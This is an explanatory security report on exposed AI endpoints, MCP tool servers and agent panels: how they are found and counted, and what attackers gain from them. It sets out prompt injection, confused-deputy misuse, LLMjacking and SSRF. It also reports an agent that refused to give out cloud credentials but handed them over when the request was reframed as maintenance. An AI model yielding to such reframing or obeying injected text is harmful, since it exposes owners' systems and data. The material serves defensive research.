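# Publicly exposed AI endpoints, chatbots and agent APIs as entry points for attackers

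## What an exposed AI service is and why attackers want one

An AI endpoint is a network address where software accepts requests for a language model or an agent, which is a model that can use tools such as a database query or a command line to carry out tasks. A company creates one when it puts a chatbot on its website, as does a developer who runs a model on a rented server. An endpoint is exposed if anyone on the public internet can reach it, and open if it also answers requests without a login. Owners sometimes leave an endpoint open on purpose. A shop, for example, wants strangers to use its chatbot. But every exposed endpoint adds to the owner's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can send input to the owner's systems, and some endpoints are connected to many of those systems.

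### Five kinds of service

The website chatbot is the most familiar kind of exposed AI service. It accepts text, and sometimes files or images, from any visitor and passes the input to a model along with the operator's instructions. Some chatbots have no access to other data or systems. Others use retrieval, which means the software searches the company's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. The most capable ones call tools that read a customer's account or issue a refund.

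A model server loads a model into memory and answers requests for it over a network. Examples are Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own hardware, and vLLM, which suits heavier traffic. Chat is a small part of what such software accepts. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists 158 operations from the documentation of 15 packages for running models and building on them. Only 23 generate text or chat. Another 28 load, list, delete or inspect models, 19 upload, download or delete files, and 16 manage interactive programming sessions. The programming sessions come from general developer tools among the 15 packages, such as Jupyter Notebook. A plain Ollama server accepts considerably fewer of these operations and mostly gives access to its own hardware and models.

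Companies that pay several model providers often send their requests through a model proxy. LiteLLM, one such proxy, offers a single address for more than 100 providers, which can also pass on calls to tools and other agents. The operator stores the company's provider keys in the proxy and gives each person or application a "virtual" key with its own budget and list of models. The administrator has a master key that can create these virtual keys, according to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*. A thief who has the master key can run up bills on every account behind the proxy.

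A tool server offers functions for agents to call, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside software. A client connects and requests the list of tools, the server returns their names, descriptions and parameters, and the client calls the one it needs. Tools can give access to almost any system. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a survey by the cloud security company Wiz, found production databases, internal mailboxes, issue trackers and systems for managing staff permissions behind the tools.

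The last type of exposed service is the agent control panel, the web page or gateway through which someone instructs and configures an agent. The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes a gateway that serves the control page and the programming interface on one port. Anyone with the shared token or password gets full operator rights over that interface, even if they request narrower ones. OpenClaw assumes that one trusted person operates the agent, so by default it lets the agent run commands on its host without an approval prompt, which makes access to the panel nearly equivalent to access to the machine.

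### How a service becomes exposed

Every network program listens on one or more addresses. A program that listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from the same machine. One that listens on all interfaces, written 0.0.0.0, accepts connections from any computer with a route to it. On a server with a public address, that means the whole internet unless a firewall blocks the connections.

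Ollama listens on loopback by default, and the operator can change this with one environment variable. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and the scanning firm Censys, gives the same account, but Hou and colleagues state that Ollama is public by default. Ollama's documentation is the better source on this point, though containers may explain part of the disagreement. The documentation's sample Docker command publishes the server's port, and Docker publishes ports on every interface of the host unless the operator specifies one.

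A server that listens only on the loopback address can still be reachable from the internet. Ollama's documentation shows how to place the server behind a web proxy or a tunnel, which forwards outside traffic to that address. None of the three sample configurations adds a login.

Containers, which package a program with its own isolated network, change the default because loopback inside a container means the container itself, and nothing outside can reach a program that listens only there. OpenClaw therefore listens on loopback on an ordinary computer but on all interfaces in a container, an exception that OpenClaw's *Security* describes as deliberate. It will not start on a non-loopback address unless the operator has configured a login, so it can be exposed without being open. With Docker, traffic to a published container port takes a different path through the Linux firewall from traffic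 to an ordinary program, so outsiders may still be able to connect after an operator blocks the port in the usual place.

AI services also become exposed through cloud platforms. Wiz most often found a managed cloud endpoint that was reachable from the internet by default, with credentials for the company's internal systems inside the deployment and no login required. More ordinary exposures happen when a developer opens a port to show a colleague a prototype, moves on to other work and leaves the test system running. Scans can show that such a machine responds but not why it is there, so they cannot establish how much exposure began this way.

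Sometimes the login is missing because the protocol never required one. The first widely used version of MCP had no authentication. A revision in March 2025 added it through OAuth 2.1, a web standard in which a separate server issues each caller a token to send with every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, still marks the mechanism as optional. Nearly all the exposed servers in Wiz's survey negotiated the original version, which lacked authentication.

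A login may also protect only part of a service. vLLM's *Security* explains that when an operator sets an API key, the server checks it only for requests whose path begins with one of four prefixes. Other paths on the same port need no key, including one that runs the model just as the protected paths do, one that pauses generation for everyone, and one that can change the model's weights. The same page warns operators not to rely on the key alone. An administrator who tests the main chat path without the key will get an error, but that doesn't show that the rest of the server is protected.

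### An online shop's order assistant

Suppose a shop adds an assistant to its website, and a logged-in customer asks it about order 5012. Two kinds of check should protect the exchange at different points. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that caller may see or do what they have requested.

1. The browser sends the message to the shop's chatbot API, with the conversation so far and the customer's session token. The API should authenticate the customer here, by checking the token and finding the account it belongs to. The customer controls everything else in the request, including the conversation history, which an attacker can forge.
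2. The chatbot API assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the history and the new message. It sends this to a model server, or to an outside provider through a model proxy, and authenticates itself with a key that the customer never sees.
3. The model returns text. In this case the text is a structured request to call the order-lookup tool with the number 5012. The model has no connection to the database. The chatbot API reads the request and makes the call.
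4. The tool server should authenticate the chatbot API, so that nobody else can call the tool, and then authorise the lookup: does order 5012 belong to this customer? The customer's identity has to come from the session in step 1, never from the model's text, because the customer can influence that text.
5. The tool queries the database through an account of its own. If that account can read orders and nothing else, a failure in step 4 does less damage.
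6. The order's status goes back into the prompt, the model writes a reply, and the browser displays it.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong without noticing. The shop instructs the assistant to discuss only the customer's own orders, and the demonstration goes well, but the lookup tool accepts any order number from anyone. An instruction in a prompt affects what the model is likely to write, but it doesn't verify that an order belongs to the customer.

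The chain also contains more than one possible endpoint. If the shop's tool server is exposed and open, an attacker can skip the first three steps and call the order lookup directly, and securing the chatbot does not prevent this. An attacker can also directly call the model server in step 2 if it is exposed and open, but would gain something different from it.

### What an attacker can gain

An open model server gives attackers free use of the expensive hardware needed to run a large model. The owner pays for the machine and electricity while the attacker collects the output, which SentinelLABS sees as an advantage for high-volume work such as spam and phishing. An attacker with a stolen key to a model proxy can similarly run up the owner's bill with the model provider. Security researchers call this unauthorized use of someone else's model access or hardware LLMjacking. A server's location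 can also be valuable, because many exposed Ollama servers sit on home connections and websites tend to treat traffic from a home IP address as human.

The second thing attackers can gain is data. One tool server in Wiz's survey returned a named person's retirement-account balance with no login. Another gave anonymous callers the results of a company's entire application-security programme, down to the file and line of each finding, and a business-reporting platform let them run any query across every connected database. SentinelLABS argues that exposed model servers can also leak documents, since an outsider could ask a system with retrieval to summarise a project plan, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers saw servers that offered both a chat model and an embedding model, which retrieval uses to match questions to passages. This suggests that someone runs retrieval there,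 but it does not establish that a stranger can read the documents through that server.

The third gain, stored credentials, matters because they can give an attacker access to other systems. Some tools return credentials directly. Wiz retrieved a database connection string that included the password, and cloud logs that contained API keys. Attackers can also obtain credentials through server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which they make a server send a request to a destination they could not reach themselves. AI services offer many openings for SSRF because they fetch content from other addresses. For example, a model server that accepts images by web link will download whatever the link points to unless the operator restricts it. The favourite target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine collects temporary credentials for its own use. Wiz reached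 it through a small number of exposed tool servers and received working credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also describes the reverse attack, in which a malicious tool server feeds internal addresses to the clients that connect to it.

The fourth gain is the ability to act through the service's tools. Wiz found tools that create, change and delete customer records or the applications in a permissions system, and one that sends a text message or email to a whole group. The researchers did not call them, for fear of doing damage, so some might have failed if called. A few servers offered an entire agent with command-line access as a single tool. SentinelLABS reports that nearly half the Ollama servers it observed advertise tool-calling, which means that the model can write a request for a tool, as in step 3 of the shop example. The tools themselves usually belong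 to the program that calls the server, so tool-calling is weaker evidence than SentinelLABS suggests that a server can execute code and reach outside systems.

### How a language model changes the problem

An ordinary web API accepts only fields with a known form, such as an order number or a date, while a chatbot accepts any text. The model doesn't keep its operator's instructions apart from the rest of this text, because it receives everything as one stream and only predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how this makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the service. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it somewhere the system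 will later read. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, or an attacker might plant instructions in a product review that an online shop's assistant retrieves.

That title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anything will remove the problem as parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

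An AI service's outputs can also vary. One agent in Wiz's survey refused a blunt request for cloud credentials, then provided them when the researchers described the same step as routine maintenance. A tester can therefore conclude little from one refusal about how an agent will respond to the next attempt or to the same request in different words.

An attacker who only wants to stop an AI service can do a lot with a few requests. A request to an ordinary API usually takes very little processor time, while a request to a model can occupy a graphics card for seconds or minutes, and the caller can partly control how long. vLLM lets a caller ask for up to 16,384 alternative answers per request by default, though its developers suggest a limit of 64 or 128 for public services. They also describe a compact data format in which a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory.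 vLLM now has a size limit to prevent this.

Wiz adds that tool servers return a description of themselves on request, and because they all use the same protocol, one program can query any of them. Ordinary APIs can also publish a machine-readable description, but many do not, and each needs its own client.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is dangerous mainly because the model often has far more permissions than the person typing. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own broad permissions on behalf of a caller who has few.

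The name comes from a story that the systems architect Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A time-sharing company had a compiler that wrote its debugging output to any file the user named. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Each line of the code was correct when its author wrote it, but the compiler had two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, and no way to specify which one it was using.

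An open tool server creates almost exactly the same confused deputy problem. It holds a database password or an access token and uses it to carry out requests from anyone. The database receives a valid login and a well-formed query, so no alarm goes off. In the shop example, the deputy is the assistant, which has a lookup tool that can read every order. MCP's own documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in how some servers obtain a user's consent.

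Hardy's solution was to make the caller pass the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would write debugging output with only the user's rights. David C thinks language models are harder to fix and calls them "inherently confusable", because anyone who can get text in front of the model can influence which request it makes. That is true of the model, but the shop doesn't have to fix the model. If the lookup tool checks each order against the logged-in customer, it won't return anyone else's order, even to a confused assistant. David C draws a similar lesson from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so. This rule is awkward to apply to an assistant whose purpose is to read email from strangers and act on it.

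### What stays the same

An AI service runs its model behind a web server, which has ports, passwords and bugs like any other. It can therefore have familiar weaknesses, such as an open port or server-side request forgery (SSRF), an old web flaw. SentinelLABS concludes that exposed model servers need the same authentication, monitoring and network controls as any other system that outsiders can reach.

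Their software flaws also appear in the same public records. A CVE is the public identifier for a known software vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let callers use vLLM's API without the key the operator had set. The flaw affected versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 and came from the general-purpose web software beneath vLLM, not from the language model.

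A CVE shows that a flaw exists but doesn't show whether attackers have used it. To find out, defenders check the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up through *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies. CISA adds a vulnerability when it has reliable evidence that attackers are using it. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weaker evidence, because attacks can go undetected or unreported.

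## Internet scans of model servers: how they are found and counted

No public register lists exposed AI services, so researchers count them by contacting large numbers of internet addresses and recording which services respond. Their totals for Ollama alone range from 1,139 to 175,108 servers, largely because the teams searched different places, for different lengths of time, and used different definitions of a server.

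### How a scanner finds a model server

The internet's older addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many, so scanners need a list of likely addresses or names. At each address, the scanner tries to connect to one or more ports, the numbered channels that let several programs share a machine. Scanning only Ollama's default port, 11434, misses many servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) draws on scans of all 65,535 ports, and over 25% of the Ollama servers in it were not on the default one. Some used ordinary web ports. Others used port numbers that were close to the default or apparently random, which Censys suspects were attempts to hide.

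An answer on a port shows only that some program is listening there. To identify the program, the scanner examines how it answers network requests, a method called fingerprinting. One clue is the banner, a short text that many services return to anything that connects. Others are a web page's title, the headers sent with it, its browser tab icon, and a reply from an API path that only one product uses. Hou and colleagues catalogued these features for their 15 packages, tested the catalogue on installations they already knew about, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

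Identifying a program by a single feature can produce false matches. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* describes a search that combined Ollama's default port with its name in the banner. Cisco's researchers also treated a header naming Uvicorn, a general-purpose Python web server, as a sign of Ollama. That header is weak evidence, because Ollama's developers wrote its server in Go, not Python. A machine that sends it probably has another program in front of Ollama, or one that imitates Ollama. Page titles can also produce false matches. Hou and colleagues searched for the chat program Jan partly by its title, but "Jan" is also a first name and short for January. They counted 28,445 copies of Jan, but only 5 of the 380 they sampled answered a request.

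Few researchers sweep the internet themselves. Search engines such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA scan it continually, store the replies and let users search them. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, list uses for such data, such as fixing vulnerabilities and uncovering infrastructure that attackers control. Cisco chose Shodan partly for ethical reasons, since searching stored records doesn't touch the machines themselves. The search was also quick, finding over 1,000 Ollama servers in the first ten minutes. An attacker can run the same search. A study that relies on a search engine also misses whatever the engine misses. Cisco mentions servers behind firewalls, servers on networks that have opted out of Shodan's scans, and servers behind proxies that strip out the identifying headers.

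Researchers can also find AI servers by their hostnames, because people tend to name servers after what they do. A website that offers encrypted connections needs a certificate for its name, and the organisations that issue certificates record them in public Certificate Transparency logs. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how the security company Intruder searched these logs for hostnames that began with generic AI terms or referred to popular AI software. The search produced just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. This method can find sites that a scan of addresses misses, because one address can serve many websites and return a different one for each hostname. But it can't find servers that have no hostname. More than 210,000 of the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain, so a hostname search would have missed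 about two thirds of them.

### Checking whether a server answers

The last step is to contact the server and test what it allows an unknown caller to do. The least intrusive test requests information such as the list of installed models. A stronger test sends a short prompt. Cisco's tool asked a question with a known answer, "4", and checked the status code returned with the reply. A code of 200 means the server accepted the request, while 401 or 403 means it refused because the caller lacked permission. The answer matters too, since some web servers return 200 for any request, even one they can't process. Intruder sent the word "Hello". Censys asked every model on each server about its purpose and its prompt.

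Even a prompt as short as "Hello" uses a little of the owner's computing power and may cause the server to load a model into memory, but it doesn't change the server's settings or files. A check becomes an intrusion when the tester gets around a login, changes or deletes something, reads other people's data, or uses the server's tools to act on another system. The legal boundary varies between countries, and a missing password doesn't amount to permission.

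Some published studies have not kept well away from that boundary. Censys asked models for their prompts, which an operator might consider confidential. Intruder's researchers looked through one user's conversations on an open chatbot. Hou and colleagues describe their requests as read-only, yet their results include responses from Ollama's functions for creating, copying and deleting models. The delete function responded in 109 of 384 cases. A request to delete a model that doesn't exist would do no damage, but they don't say whether they took this precaution. An outsider has little reason to go so far, since a server that gives its list of models to an anonymous caller plainly requires no login for that function.

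### The main counts of Ollama servers

SentinelLABS and Censys produced the largest count by scanning repeatedly for Ollama over 293 days. They collected 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines identified by their internet addresses) in 130 countries.

Several smaller counts date from 2026. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) covers only servers that required no credentials. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) reran Cisco's Shodan search and found over 25,000 hosts, about 7,600 of them in the European Union. A longform.social comparison of Shodan and Censys (2026) put the number between 25,000 and 30,000 on 11 May.

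| Source | Date | Method | Ollama servers found | Result of test requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA search | 155,423 | 309 of 384 sampled servers answered at least one request (80%) |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly 2025 | Repeated scans with Censys | 175,108 | No share reported |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan search | 1,139 | 214 answered with a live model (19%) |
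| Censys | September 2025 | One-day snapshot | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys | About 1,500 of the 10,600 answered a prompt (14%) |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Count of servers without credentials | About 12,000 | All open by definition |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan search | Over 25,000 | No share reported |
| longform.social | May 2026 | Shodan and Censys compared | 25,000 to 30,000 | No share reported |
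| Marr | 2026 | Certificate logs and hostnames | Over 5,200 | 1,652 answered "Hello" (about 32%) |

### How many exposed servers are open

The percentages in the last column range from 14% to 80%, but they don't measure the same thing. Cisco's researchers could reach all 1,139 servers without a login. Cisco's 19% is the share of those servers, 214 in all, that had a model running that answered the question. The rest had no model loaded, but an attacker might still upload one or change the server's configuration.

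The comparison between Intruder's result and Cisco's doesn't support Marr's conclusion that the problem is getting worse. Intruder sent its greeting only to servers that listed a model, so it left out the idle servers that make up about four fifths of Cisco's total. Leaving them out would raise Intruder's percentage even if nothing had changed.

Tests that depend on a prompt probably undercount open servers, because a server that fails to answer may still be open. It may be too slow, or it may not have enough free memory for the model. Censys found 371 servers that answered only the question about their prompt and 76 that answered only the question about their purpose, but it could not tell whether timeouts were responsible. The servers that did not answer Intruder's prompt had already returned their model lists to an anonymous caller.

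Hou and colleagues used a broader test, which helps explain their much higher figure. Of the 384 Ollama servers they sampled, 289 listed their models and 220 responded to a request for text. Only 9 returned a version number, which Hou and colleagues attribute to owners hardening their servers. Hiding the version number while letting strangers run the models would be an odd choice. Errors in the requests, or decoys that imitate only some of Ollama's functions, could produce the same result.

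The share of installations left open varies widely by software. Open WebUI, a chat website that people often put in front of Ollama, normally asks users to log in. Only 2 of the 381 copies that Hou and colleagues sampled responded, and Intruder found 24 without authentication among more than 12,000. Both rates are well under 1%, although the two teams used different methods. Intruder found higher rates for two tools that people use to build agents: 92 of over 2,650 Flowise installations exposed their workflows, and 25 of over 300 Langflow installations had no authentication.

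Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 exposed services in total. Applying their response rate for each package to the number of services found implies that about 133,000 would have answered at least one request, and roughly 94% of those would have been Ollama servers. Most of the other packages had response rates so low that the total is a poor guide to how many were open. For example, only 10 of 362 vLLM servers responded. Some of the other 352 may have required a key, and others may have been a different program that the fingerprint wrongly matched. The total also includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, which many people use for work unrelated to language models.

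### Snapshots and cumulative totals

A snapshot counts the servers visible at one time, while a cumulative total includes every server seen at least once during a study. If new servers replace old ones, the cumulative total grows even when the number online stays the same. This explains most of the apparent conflict between one study's count of 175,000 hosts and another's count of 25,000.

If the number online is roughly steady, the average length of time that a host stays visible follows from two divisions:

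- 175,000 hosts ÷ 293 days ≈ 597 new hosts a day
- 25,000 hosts visible at once ÷ 597 new hosts a day ≈ 42 days

A host would then be visible for 42 days on average. This estimate counts hosts already online on the first day as new arrivals. Excluding them leaves about 150,000 arrivals over the period, or 512 a day, and raises the average to 49 days.

The two inputs come from different scanning services and dates. SentinelLABS used Censys scans, mostly from 2025, while the figure of 25,000 comes from a Shodan search in April 2026. The Censys snapshot from September 2025 is a closer match. Its 21,100 hosts would give an average of 35 days, or 18 days if we count only the 10,600 that remained after Censys removed suspected decoys.

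SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, an average of about 24,700 a day and 41 per host over the whole study. If the scanner recorded each visible host about once a day, roughly 24,700 hosts were online on an average day. This is only a rough estimate because SentinelLABS doesn't state how often it recorded each host, but it is close to the Shodan and Censys snapshots. The large total for the whole study and the smaller snapshot counts could therefore describe the same population.

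Few hosts were observed close to the average number of times. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them exactly once, while about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Hosts in this persistent core averaged around 240 observations each, compared with 11 for the rest.

Some hosts in the "persistent" core must have been unreachable on the day of the Censys snapshot, which contained fewer hosts in total than the core does. SentinelLABS identified a more dependable group of 5,000 hosts that were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models on average. An attacker who wants steady free computing power would look for machines like these. They are also the easiest to find again for someone trying to warn their owners.

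### Decoys, duplicates and changing addresses

Some exposed servers are honeypots, decoys set up to record what attackers do. Censys suspected honeypots because over half of the 21,100 hosts it counted were in a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest network, offered more than 26. Ordinary machines rarely run dozens of unrelated services, but a honeypot may run them to attract many kinds of attacker. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which halved its count.

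That rule is crude because it could remove a busy real server and would miss a decoy that imitates only Ollama. Still, the size of the correction matters for the other studies. SentinelLABS describes no step that removes decoys, and because decoys tend to stay online for long periods, they may be overrepresented in its persistent core.

Decoys may also have inflated the count by Hou and colleagues, who found 155,423 Ollama servers in April 2025, more than seven times the number in the Censys snapshot five months later. 80% of the sampled servers answered, which counts against the explanation that FOFA kept old records of servers that had since disappeared. Duplicates are more likely to have contributed. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain on only two IP addresses, and they attribute such clusters to owners who deploy the same ready-made software many times. A decoy, or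 a web server that returns the same page for any hostname, could look identical in a search engine. The sources don't show how much each of these contributes.

Changing addresses also inflate cumulative totals. Many home internet providers give a customer a new address from time to time, and a scanner that identifies hosts by address will count the same machine again. If an address changed once a month, one server would appear as about ten hosts in a 293-day study. This could affect the SentinelLABS total considerably, since 56% of its hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home connections. Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of servers, because several servers behind one address would be recorded as one.

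Better fingerprinting can make it look as if the number of servers has grown. insecurestack compares the 25,000 hosts from April 2026 with Cisco's 1,139 and calculates a 22-fold increase. The author attributes part of this to Shodan's improved fingerprinting but argues that it can't explain all of it. The Censys snapshot suggests that improved fingerprinting and the limits of Cisco's search together explain nearly all of the increase. Censys found 21,100 hosts in September 2025, when Cisco published its count. The April 2026 figure is less than a fifth higher, and it comes from a different scanner.

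Counts of Open WebUI installations vary similarly with the fingerprint and search method. longform.social reports about 63,000 installations from a Censys search of page titles, while Hou and colleagues found 37,242 through FOFA a year earlier and Intruder found just over 12,000 through hostnames. Some of the difference may be growth, but the methods differ too much to tell how much.

A falling count can also mislead. According to another article on longform.social (2026), a machine drops out of the total when its owner closes the port a scanner is looking for, even if a remote-desktop service on it is still exposed. The article is about OpenClaw, but the same applies to model servers.

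### Growth since October 2025

The best evidence of a trend comes from Censys, which used its own scanner at the start and end of a nine-month period. It announced in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% over that time (Censys, 2026). *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the full report, in which the count rose from 164,088 IP addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products. By comparison, the number of exposed industrial control systems rose by about 4% in two and a half years.

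An earlier preview from Censys (2026) gave higher figures for 43 products, about 183,000 in October and over 294,000 nine months later. The full report's totals are lower even though it covers one more product, and the reason is unclear. Both figures fell by roughly a tenth, as they might if Censys had applied a stricter rule for excluding false matches to the whole period. In August 2026, Censys removed some hosts from its industrial control figures after deciding that they were probably not real devices, but it has not connected that correction with the AI figures. Growth was similar in both versions, at 61% in the preview and 63% in the full report, so the revision affects the estimated size of the population more than the trend.

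Most of the increase comes from products other than model servers. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels in the July data, and OpenClaw had no control panel until January. OpenClaw could therefore account for about half of the 103,827 addresses added. Together with n8n, a workflow tool that can connect agents to other services, it makes up as much as 63% of the July total. The preview also shows rapid growth in some smaller products, with exposed installations of LiteLLM, the model proxy, up 97% and those of Langflow up 169%.

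Censys also chose which products to count. A list of 44 products will include more exposed addresses than a list of 15, and any list will miss software that a company wrote for its own use. A shop's own chatbot, for example, may look like any other web page to a scanner. The totals therefore leave out many services that the public uses and include some automation software that its owners may not use for AI.

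### What replies reveal about the models

An open Ollama server returns details of its models to anyone who requests them, so scans reveal much about what attackers could use. Most of the models are small. In the Censys snapshot, about 87% of running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, and just over 1% took up more than 50. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. An attacker could use a model this small to write spam in volume, but it would be much weaker than the leading commercial models.

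Some servers offer access to stronger models. Marr reports that 518 of the models on the servers Intruder examined were wrappers for well-known commercial models, meaning the server passes requests to an outside provider. Anyone who uses such a server without permission may run up the owner's charges with that provider as well as use the owner's electricity.

SentinelLABS also found that the servers resemble one another. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families held the top three places whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days online. Nearly half the hosts stored models in the same compressed format. SentinelLABS argues that a flaw in how such models process certain text could affect much of the server population at once. This is plausible, since attackers have exploited uniform software before, but the scans don't show that such a flaw exists.

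More than 48% of hosts advertised tool-calling, but their owners had not necessarily connected any tools. SentinelLABS counted 201 hosts that used standard instructions telling a model to ignore its safety restrictions. It considers this a minimum because its researchers could see only the instructions that servers returned through the API.

### What a scan cannot show

An IP address usually identifies a network, not the person or company running the server. If the address belongs to Amazon, the server is probably run by one of Amazon's customers, whom Amazon can identify but the people scanning cannot. Similarly, the internet provider can identify the customer behind a home connection. Even sorting hosts by type of network is difficult. When SentinelLABS grouped networks by their registered type, fixed-line telecoms accounted for 56% of hosts. When it grouped them into broader tiers of infrastructure,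 large cloud companies accounted for 32%, and telecom or residential networks for another 32%. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of hosts had no classification.

Cisco found custom models whose names identified the organisation hosting them, and withheld those names. But most servers run common models under their usual names, which don't reveal the owner, so a researcher who finds one can often notify only the network operator.

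Learning what data a server can access is harder still. Some of the replies to Intruder's "Hello" suggested medical uses, and one described the model as an assistant for managing cloud systems. Such replies may reflect the operator's instructions, but models can also make up descriptions of themselves. When Censys asked for a prompt, one model returned text identifying it as ChatGPT, which might have come from its instructions or its training. A researcher would have to request patient records to find out whether a medical assistant could retrieve them, and that would be an intrusion. Marr notes that Ollama doesn't store messages itself, so an open server doesn't automatically expose past conversations, though other software connected to it might.

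A scan also can't establish whether anyone has attacked a server. The scanner receives only the replies to its own requests, so a server that has generated spam for strangers for a month can return the same list of models as one that nobody else has found. Evidence of misuse would be in the owner's logs or electricity bill. Sabin adds that the Censys findings don't establish that attackers could exploit the systems it counted. A scanner can often read a program's version number and match it to a known flaw, but the owner may have disabled the affected feature or blocked the request that triggers the flaw.

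## Internet scans of tool servers and agent control panels

An open tool server returns a list of the functions it offers, with a description of each. Scanning tool servers can therefore reveal more than scanning model servers, which identifies the models an outsider could run. Researchers have used these lists to estimate what kinds of systems lie behind exposed tool servers, but the lists contain only what developers chose to include.

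### How a client and a tool server introduce themselves

Every version of MCP up to November 2025 begins with the same handshake:

1. The client sends a request named "initialize", which gives its name, the protocol version it wants and the optional features it supports.
2. The server replies with its own name, version and features. It may also issue a session ID, which the client attaches to later requests.
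3. The client confirms that it is ready and requests the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and the inputs it accepts.
4. The client calls a tool by sending its name and inputs.

An agent needs the list because it may not have connected to the server before. The first three steps are the same on every server, so one program can inventory any open tool server without knowing anything about the company or database behind it.

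The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's features, so a client can request the list of tools in its first message. Servers must also support a discovery request that returns their versions, features and identity in a single reply. These changes reduce the number of messages needed to inventory a server.

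The change could also distort future counts. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), an older client fails when it connects to a server that supports only the new revision. A scanner that recognises servers only by the old handshake would miss such servers, and its total could fall as owners upgrade. The effect may be small for now, because servers can support both old and new clients and have a reason to do so while the official TypeScript client still uses the old handshake by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

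### What the protocol requires about login

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has never required a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth 2.1 as mandatory from March 2025, but authorisation is marked as optional in the March 2025 specification, and the November 2025 version has the same wording.

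The Model Context Protocol's rules have become stricter only for servers whose owners choose OAuth. Such a server must reject tokens issued for other servers, and the client must send its token with every request. Since July, clients must also check which login service a reply came from, if the reply names one, and may not reuse one login service's credentials with another. A server with no login still complies with the protocol, so a compliance test won't flag the missing login.

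### How many tool servers are exposed

In the earliest of these counts, from 2025, the security company Knostic used more than 100 Shodan filters to find 1,862 MCP servers (Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*). The researchers checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without a login. This is not very surprising, because the search targeted servers that had responded to an anonymous handshake and was unlikely to find many that required a login.

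Censys began its own scan on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses four days later. By 6 May, the count had passed 21,000, a rise of about two thirds in eight days. Most of that rise probably came from the new scanner reaching more of the internet. The 28 April count was almost seven times Knostic's total, but that difference could have a similar cause, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

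Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate servers from FOFA and Shodan, and 7,973 of them passed a check for live MCP servers. The researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one false match. Unlike Knostic and Censys, they also counted servers that required a login, so they could calculate the share that was open. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) listed their tools without a login. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and about 30% used OAuth.

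| Source | Servers found | Listed tools without a login | Servers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 | All 119 in a sample | Servers that answered an anonymous handshake |
| Censys | 12,520 | 11,379 (91%) | Servers that answered an anonymous handshake |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 3,233 (41%) | Servers with and without a login |
| Wiz | Not stated | About 70% | Exposed servers in cloud environments |

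The 1,141 services missing from the third column of the Censys row also required no login, but they didn't offer tools or anything else.

Censys found far more open servers than Zhou and colleagues did, partly because it counted differently. Over a third of the services it found respond only to requests that use the right hostname, and several of these can share an address; one address had 177. Zhou and colleagues merged results with the same address and port, which would count many such services as one. But 7,697 of the Censys services responded at a bare address, more than twice the 3,233 that Zhou and colleagues found, so gaps in the two search engines' coverage probably contributed too.

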